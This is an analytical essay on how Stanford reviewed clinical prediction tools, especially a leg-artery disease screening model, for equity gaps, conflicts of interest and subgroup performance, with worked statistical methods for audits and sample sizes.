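For the heart attack tool, the reviewers asked whether some patients would lose access to an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity that emergency staff use to detect this type of heart attack. The proposers expected to find more heart attacks without doing many more ECGs. If a department does 100 ECGs a day and the model redirects ten of them to other patients, ten people miss a test they would previously have had. This is a good trade if those ten were very unlikely to be having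 a heart attack. But if the model is wrong about one of them, that patient misses the test that would have revealed the mistake.

### The leg-artery report

In peripheral arterial disease (PAD), narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs, usually the legs. Many people are diagnosed late, when some need an amputation. People with PAD also have a higher risk of heart attack and stroke, which drugs such as statins can reduce. Clinicians diagnose PAD with the ankle-brachial index, a painless test that compares blood pressure at the ankle with blood pressure in the arm.

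Amal Ghanzouri and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, had already built models to find undiagnosed PAD, using Stanford's records of 3,168 patients with the disease and 16,863 without it. The proposers wanted to run a model of this kind on patients aged 50 or over who had no cancer, no earlier diagnosis of PAD and a primary care provider at Stanford. They also considered including patients seen in cardiovascular medicine. If a patient's score was above the threshold, the primary care doctor would get an alert, order the ankle test and refer the patient to a specialist if necessary.

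#### Simulating the staff

The reviewers used a program called APLUS to compare two ways of handling the flags. In one, an alert appears during the patient's visit, and the doctor may or may not read it. In the other, a central team of nurses reviews the day's predictions and refers patients straight to a specialist.

Every simulated patient ends up untreated, on medication or in surgery. The reviewers gave each ending a utility, a number by which they multiplied the patient's remaining years of life to allow for their quality. A healthy person left untreated gets 1. Needless medication lowers this to 0.95, and a needless operation lowers it to 0.7. Medication raises a patient with moderate PAD from 0.85 to 0.9, and surgery raises one with severe PAD from 0.6 to 0.68. They then measured each model by the share of the possible benefit it achieved:

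$$\text{relative utility} = \frac{U_{\text{model}} - U_{\text{treat none}}}{U_{\text{no limits}} - U_{\text{treat none}}}$$

Here *U* is the average utility per patient, and "no limits" means that every patient can see the specialist.

With a specialist who could see two patients a day, raising nursing capacity above about three patients a day didn't help, however many people the model flagged. In the version with alerts, the best model beat flagging everyone only if doctors read more than 40% of their alerts. It matters more who gets referred when doctors read more alerts, because the specialist then has to turn people away. At lower rates, few patients are referred and the specialist has room for most of them.

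These results are useful for deciding whom to hire, but they depend on the reviewers' generous assumptions that doctors ignore alerts at random, nurses never ignore them, and the specialist always chooses the best treatment. The reviewers also reported one average for all patients. If doctors dismissed alerts about women more often, for example, the average would not show it. With little extra work, the reviewers could have run the simulation separately for the patients named in the goal, with realistic differences in follow-up, to explore whether those patients would benefit.

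#### Income from false positives

The financial analysts expected most of the revenue to come from newly diagnosed patients who go on to have cardiovascular procedures. But they found that a "significant" part of the margin (the percentage is one of the missing numbers) would come from ankle tests on flagged patients who turn out not to have PAD. They warned that payers might scrutinize this.

There could be many such patients. One model that Ghanzouri and colleagues tested, a random forest, had an average sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.81. If 10% of patients have PAD, as in their test data, then for every 1,000 patients the model flags 83 who have the disease and 171 who don't, so about two thirds of the flags are false. The share of false flags would be higher where undiagnosed PAD is rarer.

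The hospital would therefore have a financial reason to set a low threshold. Projected fifth-year profits rise if the model flags more people or if its positive predictive value (PPV) improves. The hospital would gain from accuracy, but it would also be paid for many false positives.

The ethics section doesn't discuss this conflict of interest. The ethics reviewers warned that predictions could raise healthcare costs and lead to more procedures with side effects, such as cardiac catheterisation, but they didn't connect this to the hospital's income, even though the financial analysis is in the same report. The simulation also doesn't count a needless ankle test as a harm to a healthy person, because someone who has the test and goes home is classed as untreated, with a utility of 1. The test can, however, use up an appointment that someone else needs.

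An unnecessary ankle test is a small harm, so this conflict probably shouldn't have stopped the project. But it suggests that someone who doesn't benefit from the tests should help choose the threshold. Patients and payers are obvious candidates, and the reviewers interviewed neither.

#### The goal and the patients

The problem and needs statements are about people with undiagnosed PAD in primary care and don't mention race or sex. The goal that caused the mismatch appears elsewhere in the report, in two versions. It is to reduce missed diagnoses in "non-white non-male patients" in the summary, and to expand the "non-white-male" data in the detailed ethics section.

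To get better data, the project needs enough patients from the relevant groups to study. But it could reduce missed diagnoses even with too few patients for a statistical analysis, as long as it reached people whom doctors currently overlook.

The goal's wording is also ambiguous. "Non-white non-male" could mean everyone except white men, the reading that makes most sense of the goal, or only women who aren't white. Suppose 60% of the patients reached are white and half of each racial group are women. Then 70% of the patients are something other than white men, but only 20% are non-white women. The reviewers reported that the deployment population would be "majority white" but didn't give a breakdown by sex. On the broad reading, most patients in a majority-white population could still be people the proposers wanted to help, though the gap for non-white patients would remain.

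The reviewers found the mismatch by querying the hospital's data and comparing the result with the designers' stated goal. They credit "Alison's initial data capture", presumably that of lead author Alison Callahan.

Ghanzouri and colleagues had already published a strong hint of this, since about 70% of the patients in their study were white and only 5.8% of those with PAD were Black. The motive for the goal was still sound. A national study of primary care records found that PAD remains underdiagnosed and disproportionately affects racial and ethnic minorities and people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods (*Large primary care study outlines PAD burden and incidence in United States*, Endovascular Today).

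The share of patients who are white is a poor measure of success, though. If the goal is to miss fewer cases, the best measure is how many of the missed cases in each group the tool would find. That is hard to estimate from the records, because they don't show which cases were missed. Ghanzouri and colleagues counted people as having PAD if they had at least two diagnostic codes or mentions in their notes, and as controls if they had none. A woman whose doctors overlooked her PAD would count as a control. If doctors overlook the disease more often in some groups, the model may learn to give those groups lower scores.

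Ghanzouri and colleagues acknowledged that some labels were probably wrong and that such models can reproduce existing biases. They said researchers would need to assess performance in different groups before implementation, but published no results by group themselves. The ethics section of the Stanford report covers neither the labels nor accuracy by group. Its two-sentence equity paragraph deals only with the deployment population.

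The second of those sentences is a request for the design team to calculate whether there would be enough non-white patients to detect benefits or harms. The answer was still "currently unknown" when the reviewers recommended going ahead. The number could be too small. If 5% of the 1,400 patients affected each year were Black, a one-year trial with two equal arms would have about 35 Black patients in each.

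#### Interviews the reviewers could have used

The ethics reviewers acknowledged that they had interviewed only the design leads, had not captured other stakeholders' views, and had assessed no value collision except possible unintended uses of the predictions. These gaps matter because the method is mainly meant to find disagreements between groups.

Stanford had already collected some of the missing views. *Physician- and Patient-Elicited Barriers and Facilitators to Implementation* (Ho, 2023) reports interviews with 12 physicians and 14 patients about a PAD screening tool built on the same work. The interviews ended in May 2022, and the reviewers were writing after that, because their stage 1 report cites a paper from August 2022.

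Ho found disagreement about who should diagnose PAD. Some cardiovascular specialists thought primary care should do it, but primary care physicians said they already had many diseases to screen for, and three of the six considered PAD less urgent than heart disease. One complained that every specialist comes to primary care asking for help with "my disease". The patients were generally willing to let their doctors use the tool, but many didn't want to make decisions based on its output alone. One worried about what insurers might do with predictive algorithms.

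This is clearly relevant to the two versions in the simulation, since the version with alerts depends on primary care doctors caring enough to read them. It is less clear that the interviews would have helped with the population mismatch, because Ho recruited patients through cardiovascular physicians and so left out people who had never reached a specialist.

### How the later stages treated the question

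In stage 2, the team chose a random forest, although a deep learning model had done best in the simulation. Ghanzouri and colleagues had also found the deep learning model more accurate, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96, against 0.91 for the random forest. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The team didn't explain its choice, but one possible reason is that it is easier to see which information a random forest relies on. The stage 2 plan measures performance only by AUC, with no breakdown by patient group.

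Stage 3 returns to demographic groups with a monitoring plan that requires monthly tracking of the model's scores and flags by age, race, sex and ethnicity. But the plan is designed to detect change. If the model flagged too few Black patients from the first day, its output for them could remain stable and never trigger an alert.

The trigger also seems too weak for flags. It is a change of more than one standard deviation in the mean. If this refers to the variation between patients, and the model normally flags 10% of a group, the standard deviation is

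$$\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$$

The share flagged would have to rise from 10% to above 40% to trigger an alert, and it could fall to zero without triggering one. The trigger would be more sensitive if the team meant variation between months, but this is unclear from the plan.

The team also planned to measure how many patients were offered the ankle test and how many completed it, but the column for demographic breakdowns is blank for these measures. The model could flag many patients in a group of whom few get tested, and that would matter more to the group's members than whether their scores had drifted.

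The trial plan has a similar gap. Staff would rank eligible patients by risk and, starting from the top of the list, assign them alternately to outreach and usual care. The main outcome after 12 months would be a PAD diagnosis. The number of patients is "TBD", and so is the power calculation, which would show whether the trial is large enough to detect an effect. Since recruitment starts with the highest scores, any group whose risk the model underestimates would also be underrepresented in the trial.

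So the ethics reviewers' question from stage 1 was still open in stage 3, but the team described its plans as "detailed, feasible" and recommended proceeding. The only next step in the stage 1 summary was to find providers with enough capacity. Danton Char, the team's ethicist, is listed as a contributor to the first two reports but not the third. Perhaps nobody was responsible for checking whether the design team had done the calculation.

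The team could have done this calculation before a trial, using the list of patients the model flagged during its month-long silent run in stage 1. Counting those patients by race and sex, and multiplying by twelve, would have given a rough answer.

### After go-live

The tool went live on 15 May 2025, according to *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* (Tsering, 2025), an announcement on Stanford's own site. The workflow had changed by then. The model picks out patients, who answer questions about symptoms through the online patient portal or when they arrive for a visit. The primary care doctor gets a notification only if the patient has symptoms, and can then refer the patient to the vascular clinic.

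This change probably helps with the complaints Ho heard from primary care physicians, because it spares them alerts about patients without symptoms. It is also medically defensible, since physicians disagree about whether screening people without symptoms does any good. But Ghanzouri and colleagues note that only 10–30% of people with PAD report the stereotypical symptoms. If the questionnaire asks only about those, it will miss most of the people the model correctly identifies. The portal might also reach some groups better than others, though staff can ask the questions in person.

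The symptom questions therefore add another filter between the model and the clinic, so a count of flagged patients would no longer show who gets the test. Stanford would need to count the patients in each group at every step: flag, questionnaire, referral, test and diagnosis.

Tsering's announcement doesn't mention the goal for non-white, non-male patients. It refers to a plan for monitoring system integrity, model performance and operational impact, but has no results by patient group and doesn't mention a randomised trial. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, described the same three kinds of monitoring in *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (Healthcare Innovation, January 2026). Stanford may have an internal subgroup analysis, since a staff announcement wouldn't be expected to include one, but it doesn't appear to have published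 one as of December 2026.

An earlier pilot would have helped little even if its results were available. Stanford Health Care's *Evaluation of an Electronic Health Record-based Screening Tool for Peripheral Artery Disease* was to randomise 25 patients to each arm. If 5.8% of them were Black, as among the PAD patients in the original study, the whole trial would have included about three Black patients.

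A much larger trial may provide better evidence. UC San Diego plans to test an AI screening tool for PAD with 7,800 participants at its own clinics, the San Diego veterans' health system and Stanford. The lead scientist, Elsie Ross, helped build the Stanford models. The San Diego sites will start using alerts 13 weeks apart, in random order, so that researchers can compare clinics with and without them. Stanford will follow as a validation site. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence for Early Detection of Peripheral Artery Disease*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a planned start in July 2026 and completion of the main measurements a year later.

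The researchers intend to examine how demographics relate to testing, abnormal results and treatment among patients who triggered an alert. They should learn whether flagged women or flagged Black patients are less likely to get the test. But this analysis can't show how many people in each group had PAD and never triggered an alert, which they would need to know if the goal is fewer missed diagnoses.

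### What the ethical findings changed

None of the published reasons for rejecting a tool is an ethical concern. The executive committee rejected the heart attack tool because it would help too few patients for its cost. In Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024), Shah says more generally that a good model might help only 50 patients. The cancer tool needed full-time nurses for a small group of patients, and the sepsis tool's mistakes would cost too much relative to the benefits of its correct flags.

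All three rejected tools with a published reason needed outside financial support, and both tools that advanced were financially sustainable. Callahan and colleagues say that a tool doesn't have to pay for itself to advance, but in these six cases the table's finances column predicts the outcome much better than its ethics column. The exception is the calcium tool, which didn't advance even though it was sustainable and would have reached four times as many patients as the PAD tool. Both tools had similar findings about a mostly white population, but the PAD tool advanced anyway, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. The committee may not have reached a decision on the calcium tool yet.

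Making the cancer tool affordable could leave its ethical problem unsolved. Callahan and colleagues suggest that the tool might become affordable if it covered more types of cancer. That would spread the cost of the nurses over more patients, but the model would presumably still favour people who go to the emergency department. A reviewer who considered only why the tool was rejected might approve the larger version.

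Callahan and colleagues do give ethics a role in the decision. They describe a worthwhile project as one that helps many patients, is financially sustainable, and raises ethical concerns that the team can either monitor or fix by changing the workflow. The ethical condition is fairly easy to satisfy, because a team can nearly always write a monitoring plan. In the PAD case, the ethical finding may well be why the team tracks scores by race and sex, but the team didn't set a minimum number of patients or say what result would make them stop.

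The published record contains no case in which an ethical finding stopped a tool or visibly changed whom it would reach. There are reasons not to judge the reviewers too harshly for this. Cost can rule out a tool before its ethical problems need to be resolved, and private conversations with proposers may have led to unpublished changes in their plans. The ethics findings also appeared in the summary that executives read. For one further proposal, which used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team considered ethics so important that it did only that part of the assessment before a pilot.

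### Remedies for a mismatched goal

Once reviewers know that a tool will mostly reach people its stated goal doesn't cover, the hospital can change the goal, the population or the timing. The PAD reviewers asked for a calculation and didn't choose among these options.

The easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. The PAD team could have said that the tool finds undiagnosed disease in Stanford's primary care patients, as its needs statement already did. This is honest and doesn't delay anyone's care. But a hospital that approved a project partly because it would reduce disparities should then ask whether it would have approved the project without that benefit. Tsering's announcement describes roughly the narrower goal, but doesn't present it as a change. Recording the change and the reason for it would let the committee reconsider and stop anyone from later citing the original goal as an achievement.

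A hospital that wants to keep the goal can run the tool at other clinics. The San Diego trial does something similar by including several sites, although the veterans' system probably adds more men than women. Reviewers would have to check the model again on the new patients, and the clinics would need enough appointments for the people it flags. The eligibility rules also matter, because Stanford required a recent primary care visit, which excludes people with no regular doctor. Extending the tool to cardiovascular clinics would mainly add people who had already reached a specialist.

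Changing the outreach can help when the right patients are eligible but don't get tested. Staff could phone people who don't answer the portal questionnaire, offer interpreters or provide ankle tests closer to where patients live. They could also reserve appointments. Suppose the vascular clinic can see 500 of 1,400 flagged patients, and 30% of those flagged belong to the groups named in the goal. Filling the places in proportion would give those groups 150 appointments. Reserving half would give them 250, but would leave everyone else with 250 instead of 350, even though some of those other patients may be at higher risk. Reserving places by race would also need legal advice. Reserving them for clinics in disadvantaged neighbourhoods might achieve some of the same effect with less difficulty.

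Postponing go-live is hardest to justify if the tool is accurate for everyone and there are enough appointments. A delay meant to protect patients in the smaller group would then deny them a chance of diagnosis because there are too few of them. Delay makes more sense if the model may systematically miss their disease, or if flagged patients from the majority would take appointments that the smaller group currently gets. For the PAD tool, a pause of a few days to count the flagged patients by race and sex would have been easy to justify, and the count would have helped the hospital decide whether it needed any of the more expensive remedies.

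## Statistical checks of a model on the hospital's own patients

Stanford's reviewers found the mismatch in the leg-artery project with only a query of the hospital's records. Comparing populations like this is the easiest of three checks that a health system can run on its own data before go-live. It can then run a subgroup audit, which uses past records to compare the model's performance across patient groups, and finally a silent deployment, which requires a live data feed and usually takes months.

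### Comparing the populations

Reviewers can compare the populations in three ways:

- Comparing the training population with the deployment population shows which local patients the model has rarely or never seen. The reviewer needs the developer's description of the training data, which standards for dataset documentation ask developers to provide.
- Comparing the deployment population with the patients named in the stated goal shows whether the tool will reach the people its proposers want to help. The reviewer needs a list of everyone who meets the eligibility rules and, ideally, of everyone the model flags.
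- Comparing the training population with the patients named in the goal shows whether the model learned from enough of them. A model can have seen plenty of patients like the hospital's typical one and hardly any like those it is supposed to help.

Suppose the people named in a goal are 20% of the adults in the hospital's area, 12% of the patients who meet the tool's eligibility rules and 6% of the patients it flags. The fall from 20% to 12% means the eligibility rules exclude many of them before the model runs, perhaps because they have no regular doctor. The fall from 12% to 6% may occur because they have the disease less often or because the model underestimates their risk. Counting patients can't show which explanation is right.

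Reviewers usually compare age, sex and race because hospitals record them, but other differences may matter more. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic records software, at four US health systems. Black patients accounted for 66% of encounters at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 5% at Oregon Health & Science University, yet the model did worst at a third site, the University of Michigan, where its AUC was 0.82, against 0.85 in Oregon and 0.90 at Emory. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, and worse where patients have more complicated illnesses, neither of which a table of demographic percentages would show.

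### Whether representative training data is enough

It is tempting to assume that a model trained on representative data will perform fairly, but the evidence for this is mixed.

*Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports a model with an AUC of 0.82 for Black patients and 0.85 for white patients. The researchers point out that white patients outnumber Black patients in the records, so the trained model is more likely to reflect them. This explanation is plausible, but the same model had a slightly larger gap between patients aged 50–64 (0.86) and those aged 65 or over (0.82). Testing the explanation would require retraining the model with different shares of Black patients and everything else unchanged.

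In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) cite a study of chest X-ray models that missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one minority group, even when the overall AUC was above 0.90. They suggest that these groups were too small to influence the training, but say this is their own interpretation.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive-care patients. The model's AUC was 0.853 for patients aged 80 or over and 0.955 for those aged 18–49. The test data included 1,840 patients in the older group and 1,968 in the younger. If the training data had a similar mix, the model was trained on about as many of the oldest patients as the youngest, and the gap may instead arise because very old, very ill people are harder to rank by risk.

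*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports AUCs of 0.802 among 6,053 Black patients and 0.806 among 1,486 Asian patients, both slightly better than the 0.786 among 31,775 white patients. Performance fell with age. These counts come from the validation data, and the model was trained on different patients, so this is only indirect evidence about training. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto-area hospitals performed consistently for men and women, but its performance varied by age and diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.87 for infections and 0.77 for cancers.

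Better representation also can't correct a bad label. Adding Black patients to the training data of the algorithm that predicted spending would have made it predict more precisely how little the health system spends on them. More data doesn't correct faulty measurements either. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More readings from the same devices would contain the same error.

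Developers can also make a model fairer without finding new patients. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, researchers adjusted models for subgroups defined by combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. In one dataset, this reduced the rate of missed cases in the subgroups by 11.3% without changing the AUC.

Hoche and colleagues expect balanced data to make even performance more likely, but they think it is particularly hard to predict from the composition of the data whether or how a model will be biased. This seems right, so the hospital should take extra care in checking groups with few people in the training data, but should check the well-represented groups too.

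### Auditing groups on past records

For a subgroup audit, the hospital needs each patient's model score, group and outcome. An analyst calculates sensitivity, specificity and other measures for each group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone outside it and applies a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 20 comparisons, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Without the correction, 20 independent comparisons of a model that performs equally well in every group would produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect.

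Roy and colleagues point out that a check may find no disparity because there is none, because the analyst examined the wrong features, or because the group is too small, and that the printed output looks the same in all three cases. They tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the cause of every disparity. Their diagnostic identified the cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong columns, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was responsible, and nothing in the output indicated a failure.

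Errors in demographic records can also hide a gap in a model's performance between groups. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 for one group and 0.6 for another, and 30% of the ill people recorded in the second group really belong to the first. The audit will measure a sensitivity of 0.66 for the second group and understate the difference.

### Stanford's audit of two mortality models

Lu and colleagues audited two models that Stanford was considering for advance care planning. Epic's End-of-Life Index uses 46 pieces of information to estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Stanford's own model uses 13,189, including the tests and procedures ordered during recent hospital stays, and runs only on inpatients. The team examined the Epic model in primary care, inpatient oncology and hospital medicine (general inpatient care), and the Stanford model in the two inpatient settings.

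To calculate sensitivity, they had to know which patients were likely to die, and waiting to find out would have taken a year or more. They instead asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care (the "surprise question"). A "no" counted as a positive label.

| Setting | Model | Positive labels | Share flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
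| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary care | Epic | 68 of 338 | 9% | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Inpatient oncology | Epic | 105 of 150 | 21% | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Inpatient oncology | Stanford | 79 of 114 | 75% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Hospital medicine | Epic | 133 of 305 | 11% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Hospital medicine | Stanford | 99 of 225 | 38% | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Several clinicians considered PPV the most important measure, and by that measure both models did well everywhere. But the Epic model missed most of the patients whose deaths wouldn't have surprised their doctors, and a clinician who saw only the flagged patients couldn't have noticed this. The models differed partly because the team used a cut-off of 0.45 for Epic's inpatient scores and 0.25 for Stanford's.

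#### The men whom the Epic model missed

Performance didn't differ by sex overall. The most worrying result was for Hispanic or Latino men whose race the records list as "Other". In oncology, the Epic model flagged none of the 13 with positive labels, although it flagged 28 of 105 overall. It also missed all three in hospital medicine and the only one in primary care. The Stanford model missed both men with positive labels in hospital medicine, but didn't have this problem in oncology.

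If the Epic model's true sensitivity for these men matched its overall figure of 0.27, it would still miss all 13 about 1.7% of the time. This suggests that the model may work less well for them, but Lu and colleagues looked at dozens of subgroups and describe no correction for multiple comparisons, and a few groups would probably look this bad by chance. The 13 labels may also represent fewer than 13 men, because the team counted hospital encounters and some patients returned.

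Lu and colleagues' confidence interval for this result ran from 0 to 0, which can't be right. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws samples from the observed patients, and redrawing from 13 misses always gives 13 misses. An exact calculation gives an interval from 0 to about 0.25. They recognise the problem and say they would use exact methods for small samples in future. *One Size Fits None* (2025), which tests triage and mortality models, presents the bootstrap as a protection against spurious results in small subgroups, but the bootstrap doesn't protect against them in a case like this.

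The scores are stronger evidence than the flags because they also cover patients far from the threshold. There were three positive labels for every death the Epic model predicted in oncology overall, and nine for these men. The model may have given these men low scores partly because they were young, since it also flagged none of the 11 oncology patients aged 21–40 with positive labels. Comparing Hispanic patients with other patients of the same age would help settle this.

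#### The weakness of the labels

The audit measures the model's agreement with doctors, who are not very good at predicting which patients will die within a year. Lu and colleagues cite 16 earlier studies in which the surprise question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within that time.

When a doctor wouldn't be surprised by a patient's death and the model gives a low score, either could be wrong. Lu and colleagues lean towards blaming the model, because the oncologists gave positive labels to Hispanic patients about as often as to others. This assumes that the groups had similar risks. In hospital medicine, doctors gave positive labels to only 18% of Hispanic patients with race "Other", against 44% of patients overall. Those patients may have been healthier or younger, or the doctors may have underestimated their risk. If doctors and the model both underestimate the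 same patients' risk, they will agree and the audit won't detect the error.

A doctor can also be unsurprised by a death without expecting it. Someone with a 30% risk of dying this year will probably live, but few doctors would be surprised if they died. Positive labels should therefore outnumber predicted deaths even if a model is perfectly calibrated. The mismatch is worse in primary care, where doctors were asked about death within two years but the model predicts death within one. The ratio of positive labels to predicted deaths in primary care was 4.1, but we can infer little about the model's calibration from this. Differences in the ratio between groups are more informative.

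The comparison is also biased in favour of Stanford's model. The doctors couldn't see Epic's scores, but the Stanford flag was already in use, and one of the two oncologists who supplied the labels sometimes looked at it for patients with rarer cancers. The team also lost about 45% of the inpatient labels for the Stanford model and about a quarter of those for the Epic model because it couldn't match them to predictions and patient records.

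#### What the audit cost and who used it

Lu and colleagues presented the results to decision makers in each setting and collected ten survey responses. All ten indicated that overall and subgroup performance would affect the decision to use a model, and nine indicated the same for calibration. This is a weak test of whether audits change decisions, because the decision makers were all co-authors of the study, one seems to have responded for two settings, and the survey measured intentions rather than actual decisions.

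The responses about barriers are more useful. Eight of the ten named poor demographic data, six named poor data quality in general, and five named lack of access to data. An earlier check at one of Stanford's family medicine clinics had found that recorded race and ethnicity often differed from how patients described themselves.

The work took an average of 115 person-hours per setting over 8 to 10 months. Doctors spent only about seven of those hours answering the question. In the two settings where the team rewarded doctors with chocolate, organising the rewards took about 24 hours. Lu and colleagues estimate that repeating the work would take 75 hours, now that they have written the code. A large academic hospital can spare the time, but a small one may not have anybody who can do the work.

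### How many cases an audit needs

Lu and colleagues calculated in advance how many patients they needed to measure overall calibration. For oncology they needed 19, which is far too few to compare subgroups.

Only people who have the condition count towards sensitivity, so the precision depends on the number of cases in the group. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give a formula that they credit to Buderer:

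$$n = \frac{z^2 \, S(1-S)}{L^2 \, p}$$

Here *n* is the number of people to test, *S* is the expected sensitivity, *L* is the margin of error on either side, *p* is the prevalence, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Without *p*, the formula gives the number of cases needed.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people a year, 5% of them belong to one group, and 10% of that group are ill. The hospital then sees 500 people from the group and 50 cases each year. If the tool's sensitivity is 0.8, the margin after one year is

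$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.11$$

so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases:

| Margin either side | Cases needed | Years of screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.11 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 62 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 246 | 4.9 |
| 0.03 | 683 | 13.7 |

The large number of cases outside the group doesn't help much. If the true sensitivity were 0.7 in this group and 0.8 in everyone else, a year's data would show a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

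This is also optimistic, because the hospital has 50 known cases only if somebody tests all 500 people. If staff follow up only the people whom the model flags, the hospital can calculate PPV but does not know how many cases the model missed.

When planning to measure sensitivity, it is easy to apply the sample-size formula to all patients instead of only those with the condition. In *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions*, researchers planned to study 278 patients to measure a sensitivity of 0.85 to within five percentage points. They later realised that they needed 196 patients with lesions, or about 784 patients altogether. They had 74 with lesions, which gave a margin of about eight points. The trial plan for Stanford's leg-artery tool left the sample-size calculation to be determined.

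#### Ways round the problem

Five similar hospitals could collect the 246 cases in about a year. Each could run the same analysis and share only the results, not patient records, as Wong and colleagues did. But sites differ, so an average across them might not describe any one site. For example, the Epic sepsis model had a sensitivity of 60% at a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

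A hospital could instead collect data for longer, but the vendor may replace the model in the meantime. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a replacement in 2022, so a five-year audit begun at the first model's release would have finished after the replacement came out.

The hospital can also use evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a published study found a sensitivity of 0.8 among 200 cases from the same group, and the hospital considers its own patients similar enough to count each of those cases as half a local one. Adding these to its own 50 cases gives the equivalent of 150, and the margin falls to about 0.06. The weight of one half is a guess, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a tenth. Studies that report results by subgroup are also scarce. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, only nine of 34 registered trials of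 cleared devices reported any subgroup analysis, and only three included race or ethnicity.

Sometimes there will still be too few cases. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who treats a model as fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who treats it as unfair until the data show otherwise. Suppose a tool finds six of ten cases in a small group, and the hospital wants a sensitivity of at least 0.75. The limits for the two positions are

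$$0.6 \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.35 \text{ and } 0.85$$

Given the same data, the optimist would switch the tool on because the upper limit is above 0.75, so the tool may meet the standard. The pessimist would wait because the lower limit is far below 0.75. Waiting could deny a useful tool to the smallest groups indefinitely, even though it seems more careful. It makes most sense where a flag can do serious harm, or where the tool would replace care that already works.

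### Equal by which measure

Even with unlimited data, a hospital would have to decide which measure of a tool's performance should be equal across groups. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 in two groups, and 10% of one group and 20% of the other are ill. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 0.31 in the first group and 0.50 in the second. The tool is equally good at finding illness in both groups, but a flagged person in the first is more likely to have a needless test.

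This conflict doesn't come from a badly built model. Rearranging the formula for PPV gives

$$1 - \text{specificity} = \text{sensitivity} \times \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

If a model has the same sensitivity and PPV in two groups with different prevalence, its specificity must differ between them, unless it produces no false positives or detects no true cases.

The hospital could raise the threshold for the first group until half of its flags are correct too. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, then among 1,000 people in the group, false flags would fall from 180 to about 56, and the tool would find about 56 of the 100 ill people instead of 80. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a needless test is compared with a missed illness. The higher threshold would also mean that two people with the same score could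 get different treatment because of their group.

Hoche and colleagues say no general rule identifies the best measure. When a disease is more common in some groups, they suggest a measure that prevalence doesn't affect, such as sensitivity. They think false alarms are more acceptable than misses for a serious condition that needs immediate treatment. Roy and colleagues similarly give priority to missed cases for tools that warn of sepsis or hospital readmission. For tools that predict death in hospital, they also worry about false positives, which can push families into premature conversations about the goals of care. In Char's interviews about such a model, patients, clinicians and designers disagreed about how to weigh benefits against harms, so an analyst's choice of measure favors some of their views over others.

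The same name can refer to different fairness measures. Roy and colleagues use "equalized odds" in the usual sense, to mean equal sensitivity and equal specificity. Hoche and colleagues define it as equal AUC, but two groups can have the same AUC while the tool misses a much larger share of cases in one of them at the chosen threshold. Wong and colleagues audited the sepsis model for fairness by comparing AUC across age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no major differences beyond those they linked to how common sepsis was, but AUC alone can't show whether the alerts missed a larger share of cases in some groups.

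Achieving one kind of fairness does not guarantee the others. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, recalibrating the scores separately for each group reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs, while setting a separate threshold for each group reduced it in all 48.

Hoche and colleagues also distinguish two aims for correcting a gap. The egalitarian aim is to minimise the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups, and the maximin aim is to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. Suppose one version of a model has sensitivities of 0.76 and 0.74 in two groups, and another has 0.88 and 0.77. An egalitarian would prefer the first version, although the second finds more cases in both groups. That choice would be hard to explain to a patient in either group, so maximin seems the better aim here.

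### Running the model silently

A silent deployment tests whether the model works with data as they arrive, which records from past years can't show. The hospital connects the model to its live systems, stores the output where staff can't see it, and compares the predictions with what happens to the patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that silent running reveals the real mix of patients, equipment and ways of working, which the training data may not reflect. The hospital can also use the stored output to answer the question about the stated goal, by checking which patients the tool would have flagged and how many.

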